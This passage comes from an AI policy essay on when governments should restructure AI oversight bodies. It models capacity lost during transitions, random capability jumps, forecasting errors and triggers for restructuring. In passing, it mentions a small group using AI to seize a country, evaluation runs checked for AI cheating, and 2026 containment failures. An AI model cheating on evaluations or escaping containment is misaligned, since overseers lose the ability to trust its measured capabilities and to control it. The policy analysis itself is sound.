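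Other preparations can't wait, because the danger may arrive before AI can help with it. For instance, a small group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country, and would then control the more capable systems that followed. Some opportunities also disappear early. Countries are now setting norms for autonomous weapons that could last for decades. Rivals may agree to share power while neither knows who will win, but once one has won, it would have no reason to agree.

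MacAskill and Moorhouse's most relevant point for oversight bodies is that new institutions and treaties can take years to negotiate, and that even superintelligent AI might not speed this up dramatically. In a small example they give from the COVID-19 pandemic, a key US meeting on approving a vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out. The delay may have been due to a legal requirement that the Food and Drug Administration announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead, which better AI would not shorten.

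By this reasoning, a government could put off some of the work of writing tests and sorting incident reports until AI is better at it. It should start early on legal powers, recruitment, security clearances and relationships with developers. It could also let its testers use the best available models now, which requires no restructuring. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that British and American officials in sensitive areas cannot easily use these models.

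Better AI might also speed up the restructuring itself, by drafting rules or summarizing public comments. Suppose waiting a year cut the transition from twelve months to four. Waiting would be worthwhile if danger were constant, but would make little difference if danger doubled every year. An eight-month saving may be unrealistic, though, because much of a transition is spent recruiting people, waiting for clearances and building trust.

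MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that much preparation has little downside if the danger never comes, and compare it to home insurance, which you can't buy once you see smoke. The comparison suits hiring testers or drafting a law better than merging two agencies, because a merger reduces the agencies' capacity for a while even if the danger never comes.

### Jumps that nobody can date

A government can avoid a jump only if it knows when the jump is coming. Suppose instead that jumps arrive at random, once a year on average, with the same chance in every month. The chance of at least one during a transition of $T$ months is

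$$1 - e^{-T/12}$$

If capability jumps arrive at random, averaging one a year, a six-month transition has a 39% chance of coinciding with at least one, and an 18-month transition has a 78% chance. Under that assumption, shortening the transition reduces the risk, but postponing it doesn't, because a jump is just as likely during next year's transition. Real jumps are probably a little easier to predict, since developers sometimes announce models in advance.

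AI can also change a lot without any single dramatic release. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the rate Kinniment and colleagues found, they will double five times in 18 months, a 32-fold increase. That would take the longest horizon from 27 hours to about 860, or five months of full-time work. The increase would be only tenfold if horizons doubled about every 165 days, as they had since 2023 on METR's original set of tasks. Danger also wouldn't necessarily grow in proportion to time horizons.

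Forecasters have not predicted the timing of AI progress well enough for a government to plan around their forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and people with excellent records of predicting world events underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Most forecasters expected AI to reach a time horizon of three hours at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026, and it reached that level in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median prediction for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

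Even specialists who update their forecasts every few months have had to make large corrections. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates when AI will be so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median date had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. A government that had planned an 18-month restructuring to finish just before the original date would have started it in mid-2028, the new median date for the jump.

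In August the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported little change and somewhat more confidence. Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was already making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027, though their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. They could not say with confidence why their earlier model had been wrong.

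A government can't correct for this simply by assuming that jumps will come early, because some forecasts have been too fast. The group's best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, described AI progress from 2025 through 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%. After abandoning the 24-hour forecast as too low, Cotra guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026, but the November measurement, on a different set of tasks, was 27 hours.

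### Where the model can mislead

In the model, extra oversight later can make up for a month of lost oversight. This is wrong if a disaster during the transition is irreversible. Suppose an oversight body at full strength lowers the yearly risk of such a disaster by 1 percentage point. A restructuring that cuts its capacity by 40% for a year adds 0.4 points to the risk. If the stronger body then removes an extra 0.5 points in each of the next two years, the total risk over three years is 0.6 points lower than without the restructuring.

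A government that cares only about the total risk should still go ahead. But no later improvement can make up for a disaster in the first year. An early disaster also takes away more than a late one, including the years in which someone might have found a way to make AI safer. The government therefore has good reason to weight the first year's risk more heavily than the model does, and to give up quite a lot to reduce it.

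Nobody knows $d$, $T$ or $g$ very well. The Institute for Government's assumption about lost productivity implies a $d$ of only 0.04 for ten months. Britain's equality commission opened more than a quarter short of staff, which suggests a much larger loss. The evidence on $g$ is weaker still. International comparisons of merged financial regulators could not rule out a $g$ of zero for bank supervision. But for a body that gains the power to demand models it could not see before, $g$ might be well above 1.

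The table shows how many months a new design has to last, counted from the start of the restructuring, for the gains to outweigh the losses.

| Case | $d$ | $T$ | $g$ | Danger constant | Danger doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.4 | 12 | 0.5 | 22 | 18 |
| Small gain, as from a disappointing merger | 0.4 | 12 | 0.05 | 108 | 40 |
| Slow transition | 0.4 | 24 | 0.5 | 43 | 32 |
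| Smaller loss, for instance through dual running | 0.1 | 12 | 0.5 | 14 | 14 |
| Weak body gains major powers | 0.4 | 12 | 2 | 14 | 14 |

The uncertainty about the gain matters most. With a gain of 5%, the new design would have to last nine years if danger stayed constant, and AI policy designs are unlikely to last that long. How fast danger grows makes little difference when the gain is large or the loss is small.

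The model also assumes that a body that loses 40% of its capacity prevents 40% less harm. The loss of protection could be much smaller if managers drop the least important tests first, or much larger if the only virus specialists leave. So $d$ should measure the protection lost, which may differ a lot from the share of staff who leave.

### A date, a measurement or an incident

A government that does not want to start immediately can decide in advance to start on a set date, when AI reaches a measured level of capability, or after a serious incident.

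A fixed start date is the easiest to plan around. Staff know when their jobs will change, and developers cannot dispute whether it has arrived. If capability jumps arrive at random, one date is about as good as another. The drawback is that the date does not adjust to AI progress, so the new body starts on the chosen day even if capabilities rise much faster than legislators expected.

Tying the start of restructuring to a measured capability would bring it forward when AI speeds up and delay it when progress slows. But restructuring takes time, so the threshold has to be well below the dangerous level. Suppose a government wants a regulator ready when time horizons reach 1,000 hours, and building one takes 18 months. If horizons double every 3.6 months, it has to start at about 31 hours, just above the longest horizon METR has reported for a public model. If they double every seven months,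 it can wait until about 170 hours. The government therefore still needs a forecast to choose the threshold.

Measurement is also slow and open to dispute. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that each evaluation takes at least one to two weeks and involves around 1,000 runs, and that staff check suspicious runs for cheating. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. It had not reported horizons for several leading models, including GPT-5.5, and in March it had corrected a statistical mistake in its earlier figures.

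Small choices of method can also determine whether a model crosses a legal threshold. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts at the tasks raises the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. A model measured at 18 hours would then measure 23 to 26 hours, so whether it crosses a 24-hour threshold could depend on that choice alone. The choice of tasks matters far more. In Naam's comparison, an extrapolation from METR's measure puts the best models at 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate on September 1, while the companies' own figures imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

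MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that people will overlook a series of modest advances that together amount to something enormous. They suggest agreeing beforehand on a clear point at which everyone accepts that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as when AI has automated half the work of machine learning researchers. This measure is closer to the danger than time horizons are, but only the companies have the data. Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence of this kind from METR's report, and METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. An oversight body that used this trigger would therefore need a legal right to inspect, which the US AI center does not have.

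*Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) proposes a statistical test for accelerating progress. Such a test might be more objective, but Orban has tried it only on simulated data.

Restructuring after an incident requires no forecast, and the incident provides the strongest evidence and the most political support. But by then the harm has happened, and the body has to restructure while it deals with the aftermath, as Britain's public health agency did during the pandemic. If building the regulator takes 18 months and jumps come once a year on average, there is a 78% chance of another jump before it is ready. Legislators also have to decide which incidents are serious enough to justify restructuring. The containment failures of summer 2026 affected real organizations, but people could still disagree about whether they justified a new agency.

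| Trigger | Main advantage | Main weakness | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Everyone can prepare | Does not respond to AI progress | Moving staff and transferring powers |
| Measured capability | Responds to AI progress | Slow, uncertain and easy to dispute | Bringing a date forward, or starting stricter rules |
| Incident | Clear evidence and political support | Comes after the harm | Emergency orders |

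Congress could combine these triggers in one law by setting a transfer date, letting a measured jump in capabilities bring it forward by up to six months, and allowing emergency orders after a serious incident. Hiring would have to start before any of the triggers took effect, because trained testers would be needed from the first day.

### Which assumptions favor which position

People who disagree about restructuring may simply be putting different numbers into a calculation like this one.

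| Position | Assumptions that favor it |
|---|---|
| Leave the body alone for now | It works well, restructuring would add little, and the transition would be long; or a pause or a short peak in danger is coming on a known date |
| Restructure now | The body can do little at present, new powers would make it several times as effective, danger will keep rising, and the design can adapt to new AI systems |
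| Add capacity before replacing anything | Jumps are unpredictable, an early disaster could be irreversible, and there are enough specialists for two bodies |

Restructuring now and adding capacity first, so that the old and new structures can run side by side, may give similar results. Suppose dual running cuts the loss of capacity during the transition from 40% to 10% but lengthens the transition from 12 months to 18. If danger is constant and the new design lasts until month 36, both approaches give a net gain of 7.2 months of work. If danger doubles every year and work is weighted accordingly, restructuring directly is slightly better, with a gain of 2.6 units against 2.4. Dual running still loses much less capacity at the beginning, so it is better for anyone who fears an irreversible disaster.

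That advantage disappears if the new body recruits heavily from the old one. If the old body were short a quarter of its testers for all 18 months, the net gain would fall from 7.2 months of work to 4.5, and the government would have done better to restructure directly.
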